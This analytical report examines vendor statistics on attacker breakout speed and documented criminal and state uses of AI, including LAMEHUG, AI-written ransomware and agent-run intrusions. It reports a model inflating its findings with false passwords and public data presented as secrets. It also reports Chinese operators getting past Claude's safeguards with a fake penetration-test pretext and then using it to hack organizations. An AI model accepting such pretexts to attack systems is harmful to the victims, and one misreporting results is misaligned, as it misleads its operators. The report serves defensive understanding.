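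In 2022 CrowdStrike reported that criminal breakouts took 84 minutes on average and that 30% of them took less than half an hour. Fast breakouts were therefore already common, and slow ones raised the average. If the fast ones averaged 15 minutes, for example, the rest averaged 114. The same share for 2025 would help show whether the typical criminal has become faster or there are more fast ones, but CrowdStrike doesn't give it with the 29-minute average.

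### The 27-second record

CrowdStrike reported that the fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, the shortest it had ever observed. The record a year earlier was 51 seconds, according to Adam Meyers in Slashdot's *CrowdStrike Says Attackers Are Moving Through Networks in Under 30 Minutes* (2026), which reposts a CyberScoop story. For 2023, CrowdStrike reported a fastest time of a little over two minutes.

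CrowdStrike mentions the 27-second breakout in the foreword, the overview of trends and the press release, but does not name the group or the victim in any of them. It also does not explain how the attacker got in, what the second machine was, or whether a person or a script made the move.

An attacker can't explore an unfamiliar network by hand in 27 seconds, but could run a prepared script or log in to a second machine with a password obtained beforehand. Neither requires AI, though CrowdStrike's description doesn't rule out its use.

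Record breakout times are a poor guide to trends because the fastest of many breakouts will usually be faster than the fastest of a few. If the share of breakouts that take less than half a minute stays at one in a thousand, a company that times 100 breakouts has about a 10% chance of seeing one that fast, compared with about 86% for a company that times 2,000.

### The law firm that CHATTY SPIDER attacked

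After the 27-second breakout, CrowdStrike's press release mentions an intrusion in which data theft began "within four minutes of initial access". This was CHATTY SPIDER's attack on the US law firm, which the report does describe in detail, with a timeline to the second.

| Time from first access | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | An employee grants control of a workstation through Quick Assist |
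| 2:11 | The attacker opens Privnote, a website for self-deleting notes |
| 2:24 | The attacker downloads WinSCP |
| 2:44 | The attacker runs WinSCP, and the firewall blocks the connection |
| 2:54 | The attacker opens Google Drive |
| 3:16 | The attacker starts going through files, and continues until about 40 minutes in |
| 4:03 | The attacker starts moving data to Google Drive, and continues until 1:25:45 |

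CHATTY SPIDER gains access by voice phishing, or phishing over the telephone. CrowdStrike says OverWatch detected the activity before the theft was complete, but the timeline doesn't show the detection.

The activity on Google Drive went on for more than 80 minutes, so the defenders had far longer than four minutes to act. CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in its account of the case. The attackers were quick because they had a practised routine. CHATTY SPIDER mainly targets law firms, usually downloads the same transfer program, and had a second way to get the data out ready when the first one failed.

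The case probably has no breakout time either, because CrowdStrike says the group steals only from the first machine and the shared folders that machine can reach. An attacker who doesn't move to a second machine isn't counted in the 29-minute average, although CrowdStrike placed the story directly under its breakout chart.

### Timings from other security companies

ReliaQuest, which sells AI-based security monitoring, measures the same interval as CrowdStrike. Its annual report, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), puts the average for 2025 at 34 minutes. A ReliaQuest press release (2026) gives 48 minutes for 2024, the same as CrowdStrike's figure for that year, and describes the change as 29% quicker. The 29% is a reduction in time, so the equivalent CrowdStrike figure is 40%. The agreement between the two companies is good evidence that breakouts got faster. Their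 fastest breakouts differ more, with ReliaQuest's taking four minutes, about nine times as long as CrowdStrike's.

Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, measures the time until data leaves the victim's network. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents, found that attackers took 72 minutes in the fastest cases. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) specifies that these were the fastest 25% and gives the previous year's figure as 285 minutes. The much-quoted "4X faster" therefore covers only a quarter of the cases and doesn't show whether the others sped up.

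Sophos, a British security company, measures how long attackers take to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages an organization's accounts and permissions. Whoever controls it can usually go anywhere in the network. Tech Economy (2026) reported a median of 3.4 hours across more than 600 incidents, down from the 11 hours SecurityBrief UK had reported a year earlier. A few extremely fast attacks can't cause a 69% drop in a median, but changes in the data might. In the earlier of the two reports, Sophos added cases from customers whose systems it monitors, which helped lower another measure, the time attackers spend inside a network before detection, from four days to two.

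Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, also tracks that last measure, which it calls dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs, two kinds of case in which the median was 122 days. The rise is compatible with CrowdStrike's finding that criminals have been getting faster, because CrowdStrike's breakout average covers only criminals.

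Mandiant also published a figure that sounds like CrowdStrike's record but measures how quickly criminals who specialize in breaking in pass the access on to another group, often a ransomware gang. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. As Kutscher explains, the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the hand-off is almost part of the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022.

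| Company | What it timed, from first access | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First lateral movement by criminals (average) | 48 minutes | 29 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | First lateral movement (average) | 48 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Unit 42 | Data leaving the network (fastest 25% of cases) | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Sophos | Reaching Active Directory (median) | 11 hours | 3.4 hours |
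| Mandiant | Hand-off to a second group (median) | Over 8 hours, in 2022 | 22 seconds |
| Mandiant | Detection (median) | 11 days | 14 days |

The acceleration is very likely real, at least among the faster criminals. All five companies sell help against fast attackers, so they benefit from alarming figures. But they have different customers and measure speed differently, and every measure of the time attackers take to get from one stage to the next fell.

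Some measures of speed cover the period before first access. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average started using a flaw a week before the software maker released a fix. For flaws with published sample attack code, CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. Faster exploitation gives defenders less time to install fixes, but it can't shorten breakout time, which is measured from first access.

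### Whether AI explains the faster breakouts

CrowdStrike's press release links faster breakout to AI: "As AI accelerated attacks, the average eCrime breakout time fell to 29 minutes". In the same release, Meyers calls breakout time the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed and says that AI is compressing the time between intent and execution. George Kurtz is more specific in the report's foreword, writing that AI accelerated phishing and automated reconnaissance, "shortening the time from initial access to impact".

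Phishing comes before initial access, however, so a chatbot that writes a convincing email in one minute instead of sixty lets a criminal attack more companies but doesn't change the breakout time in each one. The same is true of using AI to research a victim in advance. Only AI that attackers use after they get in can shorten a breakout. There are examples, such as PUNK SPIDER's AI-generated scripts for extracting passwords, but CrowdStrike doesn't give breakout times for those intrusions.

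The timing doesn't fit well either. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By then, criminals' average breakout time had fallen from nearly ten hours in 2018 to 98 minutes in 2021 and about 84 in 2022. If the 2018 figure is comparable with the later ones, the average fell by about 45% a year from 2018 to 2021, which is faster than in 2025. The best argument for an AI effect is that the decline sped up again in 2025, as criminals became more fluent with AI tools, but one year's acceleration could have many causes.

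CrowdStrike doesn't compare breakout times with and without AI, though it could, for instance by timing the same groups before and after they adopted AI. Suppose that breakouts without AI still averaged 48 minutes in 2025, and that those with AI would have averaged the same without it. Even if AI cut breakout time to zero, attackers would have had to use it in 40% of breakouts to bring the overall average down to 29 minutes. If AI halved the time, they would have had to use it in 79%. CrowdStrike says attackers had evidently not adopted AI agents at scale, so on these assumptions, fully AI-run intrusions can't account for much of the drop.

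AI could still explain the entire fall in average breakout time, from 48 minutes to 29, if it helped the slowest attackers most. If a fifth of breakouts took 160 minutes and the rest took 20, the average would be 48. Cutting the slow fifth to 65 minutes would bring the average down to 29, even though attackers used AI in only one breakout in five. Kurtz writes that AI "elevated less sophisticated threat actors", so this case isn't far-fetched. Testing it would require the spread of breakout times in both years.

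Other explanations have more direct support. Feminella and Keyes found that in 47% of incidents the attackers had secured high-level privileges before they entered the network. Such attackers can skip the search for an administrator's password, on which the intruder at the furniture importer spent his 40 minutes. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in logins and access rights played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations. Remote-support programs also save time because they give an intruder a working desktop as soon as the victim clicks "allow".

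ReliaQuest says that the fastest attacks are now fully automated, with scripts and legitimate tools. Its press release attributes much of the speed to AI because 80% of the ransomware groups the company analyzed used AI, automation or both. That figure would include a group that used simple scripts and no AI. In the annual report itself, Feminella and Keyes attribute the speed to the stolen privileges and give AI a supporting role, mainly in producing lures. ReliaQuest's publicity, like CrowdStrike's, thus gave AI a larger role than the company's own researchers did.

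The faster hand-offs that Mandiant found may also have shortened the average breakout time. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it times intrusions that pass from one group to another. If it counts from the first group's break-in, a gang that used to wait eight hours for access and now gets it at once will have a much shorter breakout time without working any faster. Only 9% of Mandiant's cases followed this pattern, so the effect is probably small, although a few very long waits can raise a mean considerably.

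AI probably saved some criminals time in 2025 by producing scripts they couldn't write themselves. Stolen privileges, remote-support tools and ordinary automation seem to have mattered more. The other companies disagree with one another about AI's effect. Palo Alto Networks says AI has shortened the attack timeline, citing its use in reconnaissance, phishing and scripting. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. The subtitle of Sophos's 2026 report is "AI headline hype didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense".

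By August 2026 CrowdStrike was more careful about AI's role, at least in the speed of exploitation. It wrote that the drop in exploitation times "predates the emergence of frontier AI models", and that AI is likely to shorten them further.

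## Documented uses of AI by criminal and state hackers in 2025

CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report describes about a dozen cases of hackers using AI, with details that its counts and timings don't provide. In most of them, people planned and ran the attack and used AI for one part of it, such as writing a script or translating a lure. CrowdStrike judges that AI mainly improved techniques attackers already had and did not create new kinds of attack. The evidence that AI was involved varies a lot from case to case. It is strongest for LAMEHUG, Russian malware that contained the instructions to the AI model.

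### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, learned that emails appearing to come from a ministry official were circulating among government bodies. The attachment looked like a zipped PDF but contained a Python program. CERT-UA published its alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), a week later.

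Ordinary spying malware carries its commands with it. LAMEHUG carried plain-English descriptions of what the commands should do, and got the commands themselves from a language model:

1. The program sent a stored description to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. There Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, turned it into Windows commands.
2. The program ran those commands, which listed the machine's hardware, running programs and network connections, and saved the results in a text file.
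3. A second description produced commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's main folders.
4. The program sent everything to servers that the attackers had hijacked from legitimate owners.

The code contained the prompts and the model's name, so AI was clearly involved, but the identity of the attackers is less certain. CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, another name for FANCY BEAR, with only moderate confidence. SSSCIP, CERT-UA's parent agency, kept that qualification in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). CrowdStrike names FANCY BEAR without qualification, perhaps because it has its own evidence.

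LAMEHUG's design supports CrowdStrike's conclusion that it was not a meaningful advance on traditional malware. Its prompts were fixed, and the attackers used deterministic settings, which make a model give the same answer to the same prompt. They could have queried Qwen once in advance and pasted the answer into the program. LAMEHUG also had no way to keep running on a machine for long.

The file may have been harder to detect because it contained English sentences instead of the suspicious commands that security software looks for when it scans files before they run. CrowdStrike mentions this as a possible motive. In an advisory quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, IBM's researchers wrote that the approach lets attackers adapt during a compromise without sending new malware. That would be true of malware that takes new prompts from its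 operators, but the program CERT-UA described had fixed prompts, so the attackers would have needed a new version to ask for anything different.

The design also meant that LAMEHUG would stop working if Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access or the victim's firewall blocked the site. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists it as the first known malware to query language models as part of an attack. That justifies its fame, although a few lines of ordinary code would have stolen the same documents.

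### PUNK SPIDER's scripts

PUNK SPIDER, the gang that uses Akira ransomware, used AI after breaking into victims' systems. According to CrowdStrike, it ran scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from the databases of Veeam Backup & Replication, a widely used backup program that stores logins for the machines it copies. The gang also used scripts to shut down database services and destroy forensic evidence, which CrowdStrike says were "likely" generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek.

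CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it identified either model, or why it is more confident about Gemini. It may have found leftover chatbot text, recognized a model's style or received a tip. The answer matters little to defenders, because a script that dumps passwords does the same damage whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

CrowdStrike writes that such scripts don't fundamentally alter how gangs operate but can significantly improve the supporting work. This is plausible, because a gang that breaks into nearly 200 networks a year often encounters software its members don't know, and a chatbot can write a script for it faster than a person could read the manual. But the report gives no timings or success rates for the scripts, with or without AI. CrowdStrike's press release nevertheless says they served to "accelerate credential dumping", omitting the report's "likely".

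CrowdStrike hedges several other cases in the report the same way. It thinks the criminal groups BLIND SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER likely had AI help with the files that deliver their malware. It also thinks FRANTIC TIGER, an Indian group, likely used AI to build attacks around uncommon file formats that the group had little experience with. If CrowdStrike inferred AI use partly from that inexperience, the inference is weak, because the group could have hired someone who knew the formats.

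The report also uses the term "AI" broadly. It includes SparkCat, phone malware that reads the text in a victim's pictures to decide which ones to steal. SparkCat does this with optical character recognition, a technology much older than chatbots.

### How analysts recognize machine-written code

IBM's researchers gave more detailed reasons for suspecting that AI had written a script they found during a ransomware case in early 2026. *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* lists the script's extensive comments, careful logging and error handling, and accurately named variables, which criminals seldom bother with when they write code themselves. The script also contained an unused function, perhaps left over from several rounds of prompting. One comment called the program "polymorphic", meaning that it rewrites its own code to avoid detection, but it couldn't do that.

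The last clue is the strongest because, although careful programmers also write comments, someone who has just written a simple script rarely mistakes it for something far more advanced. IBM called the script "mediocre at best", but the gang used it to keep access to a server for more than a week.

Analysts lose most of these clues when the attacker compiles a program, which turns readable code into machine instructions and normally removes the comments. IBM expects AI-written malware to be much harder to spot once it is compiled. An attacker can also delete the comments or ask the chatbot to leave them out. Analysts therefore probably miss many cases.

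Human-written malware can also be mistaken for AI output. Some criminals copy code from tutorials, which, like chatbot output, are full of explanatory comments. In *MASCOT-Android*, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the source code of 1,093 pieces of Android malware from the code-sharing site GitHub and ran detectors for AI-written code on it. They concluded that language models were already contributing to malware, at least to some extent, but the detectors also produced false positives. Some of these errors are easy to see because the collection starts in 2011, when nobody was using a chatbot to write malware.

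Even a low false-positive rate makes a detector's flags much less reliable when machine-written code is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scripts are machine-written, and a detector catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the scripts it flags were written by people.

Identifying the particular model, as CrowdStrike did for PUNK SPIDER, is harder still, but it may be possible. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes a classifier that identified which of several language models had written a C program, with up to 95.4% accuracy. All the programs came from a known list of models, and a classifier of this kind will pick a model from its list even if the gang used a different one or a person wrote half of the script.

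### FunkLocker and RALord

CrowdStrike's evidence that AI helped write two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, comes from encryption flaws the two share. CrowdStrike says these flaws are specific to templates produced by WormGPT, a model sold to criminals as free of restrictions. Two programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake, so a common source is a reasonable guess.

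The common source might not be a chatbot. One author could have copied from the other, or both could have copied the same code from the internet. CrowdStrike's explanation is better than those if its analysts got WormGPT to make the same mistake and couldn't find it anywhere else. The wording suggests they did something like that, but CrowdStrike doesn't describe the flaws or the comparison.

AI may have written part of a third ransomware program, VECT, but the program's bugs aren't enough to show it. VECT encrypts large files in four pieces, each of which needs its own one-time number for decryption, and then overwrites all but the last of those numbers, so even a victim who pays can't get the files back. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, also found that the program ignores its own speed settings. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers thought that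 AI had written part of VECT or that its makers had used an old code base.

The evidence that AI helped write FunkLocker is stronger because it doesn't depend on the flaws. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes how the gang behind it wrote very basic English in forum posts but perfect English in code comments. Members also said publicly that AI had helped with the ransomware, and they released a chatbot for criminal work. Criminals boast, so their claims alone would be weak evidence, but the difference in the English is hard to explain unless a chatbot or, less likely, a fluent speaker helped with the comments.

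The ransomware gang FunkSec looks like a case of AI helping beginners. Check Point Research judged the ransomware's author to be inexperienced and probably Algerian, and one member asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The gang still released new versions days apart, and only three antivirus engines detected version 1.5 when somebody uploaded it to a scanning service. In December 2024 FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims, more than any other ransomware gang that month. Much of that was exaggeration, since some of the data it leaked came from older hacks by other people.

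Researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a weakness in FunkSec's encryption and used it to build a free decryption tool, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools underpin a new wave of ransomware*. They concluded that AI had helped write the malware but hadn't written all of it. RALord seems no better made. *Nova RaaS*, from the security company SonicWall, reports that the program tries to encrypt itself. The flaws in both programs are consistent with CrowdStrike's statement that less skilled attackers often can't recognize errors in AI output.

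### FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's job fraud

When a company unknowingly hires a North Korean from FAMOUS CHOLLIMA as a remote programmer, it sends a laptop to an American address. A paid helper there plugs it in and lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm. The salary goes to the North Korean government, and some workers also steal data.

CrowdStrike found that the group used AI image tools to invent applicants for the fraud, messaging services with AI features to manage several accounts at once, and coding assistants to do the work the employer was paying for. The report names ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, along with VSCodium, a code editor that is not itself an AI product.

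Some of the workers used Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic found their accounts through public reporting and information that other organizations shared privately, and could then see their requests. Most were for routine programming, rather than for inventing identities or breaking into systems. In a report on misuse, Anthropic (2025) classified 61% of the activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as other programming, 10% as preparing for interviews and 3% as server-side work. About 80% of the use was consistent with somebody already holding a job.

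Anthropic also drew the stronger conclusion that these workers couldn't write code or communicate professionally without AI. North Korea used to train them for years, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argues that AI has removed this limit.

Governments describe the workers differently. On 31 July 2026 the United States and ten allies issued a joint warning about them (CP24, 2026). *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers*, the full text published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, says the workers "often possess high-level skills". Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic saw only people who used Claude, and those who rely on a chatbot for everything will produce most of the conversations. Skilled workers who seldom need help would hardly appear in its data. Anthropic has good evidence that some unskilled workers now hold programming jobs, but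 that evidence can't show how many of North Korea's workers are unskilled people in such jobs.

Court records show that the fraud did not need AI to start. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in cases that affected more than 136 American companies. Three of the defendants, in Georgia, lent their identities to overseas workers and kept company laptops in their homes from September 2019 to November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers. That scheme earned about $1.28 million in salaries.

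The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a larger operation that ran from about 2021 to October 2024, continuing after AI chatbots became widely available. It used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million. A judge sentenced the two organizers to 108 and 92 months in prison in April 2026. The methods in the announcement are shell companies, hardware for controlling laptops remotely, and helpers who together kept hundreds of machines at home.

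Neither announcement mentions the workers using AI, but that doesn't show that they didn't. The defendants worked on the American side of the business, except for one Ukrainian who sold identities, and prosecutors can prove wire fraud without establishing who wrote a worker's code. The records do show that much of the scheme is physical. Somebody has to receive the laptop, and in June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

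The *Joint Statement on North Korean Information Technology Workers*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued with the United States and South Korea in August 2025, lists AI tools among the means by which workers disguise themselves. The July 2026 warning advises employers to watch for video feeds that seem artificially generated and profiles that read like poor machine translation. It also says that language models can now produce convincing profiles, so poor translation is becoming a less useful warning sign.

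According to the same warning, the workers increasingly use human stand-ins to open accounts, sit interviews and meet clients in person. AI probably cannot yet do all of this reliably, since the North Koreans still pay people to do it.

### Translated lures and influence campaigns

The lures that RENAISSANCE SPIDER translated into Ukrainian with AI were ClickFix pages, which pose as a robot check or a fix for a fault and get visitors to run a command on their own computers. The command led to programs that let the gang control the machine. Translation software is old, so the gang presumably gained fluency by using AI, and CrowdStrike thinks the translation made the pages more credible. CrowdStrike doesn't say how it knows the gang used AI, or whether more Ukrainians fell for the new version.

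CrowdStrike recorded 563% more incidents involving fake CAPTCHA pages in 2025 than in 2024, but it doesn't attribute the growth to AI. The trick works because people are used to following the instructions on such pages. A competent human translator could have adapted it for Ukraine.

Spies and propagandists used AI to appear legitimate. Chinese intelligence services used it to invent credible consulting firms, then approached former US government employees on recruitment sites. In 2024 and 2025, a pro-Russian propagandist used it to generate videos and imitation news sites for campaigns aimed at elections in the United States and Germany. Other campaigns used networks of fake social media accounts and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio) of politicians.

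CrowdStrike writes that AI made these campaigns more credible, but it reports nothing about their audiences. A convincing fake news site can still have few readers. The cases show that propagandists can now produce more material with less work, but they provide little evidence about whether that material changed anyone's opinion or vote.

### What hackers' forums talk about

CrowdStrike also monitored online forums for mentions of AI models throughout 2025. Users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model. Specialized criminal models, such as WormGPT, came up far less often.

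CrowdStrike attributes ChatGPT's lead in mentions mainly to its general popularity and doesn't present the mentions as a ranking of hackers' favourite tools. The posts came from non-criminal users as well as criminals. People often say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot, and many mentions are comparisons with another model.

The peaks are even less informative about crime, because most of the eight events CrowdStrike marked on its chart were product launches, complaints about a new version or ChatGPT outages. Mentions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, jumped most after it produced racist and antisemitic content. The count includes a hacker who complains that ChatGPT is down, but not one who runs DeepSeek on his own server and never posts about it.

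The tools used in the documented cases also don't match the ranking. FANCY BEAR used Qwen, CrowdStrike traced PUNK SPIDER's scripts to Gemini and DeepSeek, and it suspects that the rarely mentioned WormGPT was used for two ransomware programs. The forum data still suggest that forum users follow the same mainstream products as everyone else, and that the market for special criminal models gets more attention in the press than on the forums.

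### From single cases to a general claim

Well-documented cases show that hackers use AI in certain ways, but not how common those uses are. LAMEHUG showed that malware can query a language model during an attack on a government, and Anthropic's records show that AI is used in job fraud. Investigators find AI mainly where it leaves a trace, so they are more likely to detect its use by careless gangs than by careful ones, and to find scripts on a victim's machine than a chatbot's advice on which company to attack. An AI company can see such advice if the hacker uses its service, but nobody monitors a model that runs on a criminal's own computer. A dozen published cases could therefore come from a few dozen uses or from many thousands.

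Judging whether AI was decisive requires knowing what would have happened without it. CrowdStrike could judge this for LAMEHUG because plenty of ordinary malware does the same job. The Georgia case provides a partial comparison for the North Koreans, who were getting hired before ChatGPT existed, though perhaps in smaller numbers. There is no such comparison for PUNK SPIDER, whose members might have found or written equivalent scripts within an hour.

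By August 2026 CrowdStrike was claiming in the title of a press release that AI "is Now Embedded Across Modern Adversary Operations". That may well be true by now, but more documented cases of AI use wouldn't be enough to prove it. Proving it would require counting how often attackers used AI in a sample of intrusions chosen without regard to AI.

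## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

In most of the 2025 cases, a person decided what to do with the model's output. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools, makes many of those decisions itself. In its February 2026 chapter on AI, CrowdStrike mentioned attacks by agents only briefly and judged that hackers had "evidently not" adopted them at scale, but that changed within eight months.

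### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Suppose the intruder at the furniture importer wants an administrator's password. He asks a chatbot for a script to search the laptop for likely files, then copies the script over and runs it. It fails, so he pastes the error message into the chat and runs the corrected version. He then reads through forty results and picks the spreadsheet. The model saves him some work, but he makes every decision, so the intrusion can go only as fast as he does.

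An intruder using an AI agent states the goal once. The model proposes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. If the first search for a password fails, the agent tries another. Once it has the password, it can go on to the file server without further instructions, while the intruder starts attacking a second company.

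A harness is the software that connects an AI model to outside tools. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to its body and wheels.

By this standard, the Russian malware LAMEHUG was not an agent. A model generated its commands but never received the results, so it couldn't react to them. Ordinary attack scripts can react to results only in ways that were programmed in advance.

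People still make some of the decisions in these intrusions. IBM's definition of an agent, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), requires only "limited supervision". People have to pick the victims and find a use for what the agent steals, and in some cases they also approve individual steps. Two "agentic" intrusions can therefore differ a lot in how much people did.

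### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

According to CrowdStrike's February report, some attackers ran operations through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with minimal human oversight. CrowdStrike doesn't name a case, but the description fits a campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

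Anthropic says the group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators chose the targets and built the system around Claude. Claude then examined the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

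The operators got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company on an authorized penetration test, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and find the weak points. The Congressional Research Service notes that people reportedly took part only in strategic decisions, such as selecting targets and approving the removal of data. It contrasts this with the "vibe hacking" that Anthropic described in August 2025, in which people directed the operation throughout.

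Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. That percentage depends heavily on how one counts work. If an agent runs 2,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent took 99.75% of the actions, but the five decisions may include whom to attack and whether to steal anything. Counting actions also weights useless commands the same as useful ones. The estimate is good evidence that the operators didn't type most of the commands, but it doesn't show that the campaign needed only a tenth or a fifth of the usual skill.

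Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some researchers doubted that the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders could verify little of Anthropic's account because the company did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own records.

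Anthropic could see the instructions its model received and the replies it gave, so it was well placed to know what the model did. It was less able to judge how much the intrusions achieved, and doubts about their success are harder to dismiss than doubts about the model's autonomy. Anthropic's motives are weak evidence either way, because it used the report to advertise Claude's capabilities but also admitted that spies had talked their way past Claude's safeguards.

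### The first agent cases of 2026

By mid-2026, other investigators were describing similar operations. In testimony for a June hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness described a suspected Chinese group that had used an agent against Asian technology companies. The agent had a memory system, mapped its target and switched between hacking tools on its own. But the witness wrote that attackers were "experimenting" with such capabilities.

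The security company Deepwatch described a suspected Chinese state campaign that exploited government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators used DeepSeek to plan and Claude Code to run commands.

CrowdStrike gave its own examples in September, when Meyers counted about 26 "agentic adversaries" in an interview. He told Nicole's publication about VAULT PANDA, a Chinese group whose agent issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, and said, "We were watching it learn in real time."

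That is one command every 3.2 seconds, faster than a person can read the output of each command and type the next. An ordinary script can issue 1,100 commands in a few seconds, however. VAULT PANDA's agent would differ from a script if it chose each command based on the last result, and Meyers's remark about learning suggests that it did. But he didn't identify the victim or explain what the agent achieved, and an agent that is failing at its task can also issue many commands.

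Meyers compared such operations with CrowdStrike's breakout times, saying he meant an entire intrusion "conducted in minutes from start to finish", not just the breakout. It isn't clear whether VAULT PANDA's 58 minutes covered a complete intrusion.

In its August *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike wrote that VAULT PANDA and another Chinese group, GENESIS PANDA, had attacked within 24 hours of the disclosure of a critical flaw in a web application. CrowdStrike doesn't say in that report that either group used an agent.

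Meyers gave even less detail about REVENANT SPIDER, a criminal group that he said used an agent during an intrusion. He concluded from this that "AI agents are now part of ransomware operations". One group is enough to make that true. But the agent could have run the whole intrusion or only searched for files, so it is hard to say how far REVENANT SPIDER had moved beyond PUNK SPIDER, whose members ran AI-generated scripts themselves.

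### CrowdStrike's October report on four groups

On 21 October 2026, CrowdStrike published a report on agents in hacking operations. Geller (2026) writes in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike said it had documented several incidents that year in which AI agents "make decisions and execute commands". CrowdStrike's report covers four groups, two with sophisticated harnesses and two with simpler ones.

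The two groups with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling up an AI-run campaign is the token budget, not engineering difficulty. It also warned that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months.

AI companies charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes, where a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Agents use many tokens because the model reads a record of what has happened so far before it chooses each step. If an intrusion takes 1,100 commands, as many as VAULT PANDA's agent issued, and the model reads 50,000 tokens before each one, it reads 55 million tokens in total. Reading them would cost $165 at a price of $3 per million tokens, or $16.50 at 30 cents per million. For 200 organizations, the cost would be $33,000 at the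 higher price or $3,300 at the lower one.

An intelligence service would hardly notice either sum, but a small gang might notice the larger one, particularly if most of its attempts fail. A budget limit should therefore matter more to criminals than to intelligence services.

The success of the two groups with simple harnesses shows that an attacker can break into some organizations without elaborate engineering, which supports half of CrowdStrike's conclusion. It doesn't show the other half, that the attacker's token budget limits how many organizations it can break into. The limit could also be the number of organizations with weak defences, or the number of people available to read the stolen files and negotiate ransoms. CrowdStrike's case would be stronger if groups that spent more had more victims, or if a campaign shrank when its money for tokens ran out. The evidence may also be skewed,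 because a report about intrusions is unlikely to include groups whose simple harnesses never broke into anything.

Attackers do, however, behave as though tokens are worth saving. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups stealing credentials for AI models on a large scale and using the stolen access to run the search for more credentials. The FBI found that attackers using one popular harness mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they were cheap. This suggests that the cost of tokens is a real constraint, though perhaps not the primary one.

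### Artex

In his December 2026 CNBC interview, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, also described a Chinese toolkit with "a fleet of its own agents", whose users only have to say which company they want to break into. Thoelcke spells the toolkit's name "Artx" and quotes Kurtz as saying that "12,000 different versions" were in use.

The toolkit is almost certainly Artex. Its country of origin and the way it works both match, and CrowdStrike had published two posts about Artex in October. The spelling is probably a transcription error.

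Kurtz's figure of 12,000 versions is harder to explain. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles that anyone could reach over the internet, and the FBI expects the number of installations to be much higher once hidden ones are included. But even 12,000 installations would not all be different versions, so Kurtz may have meant copies of the code, most of them identical or nearly so.

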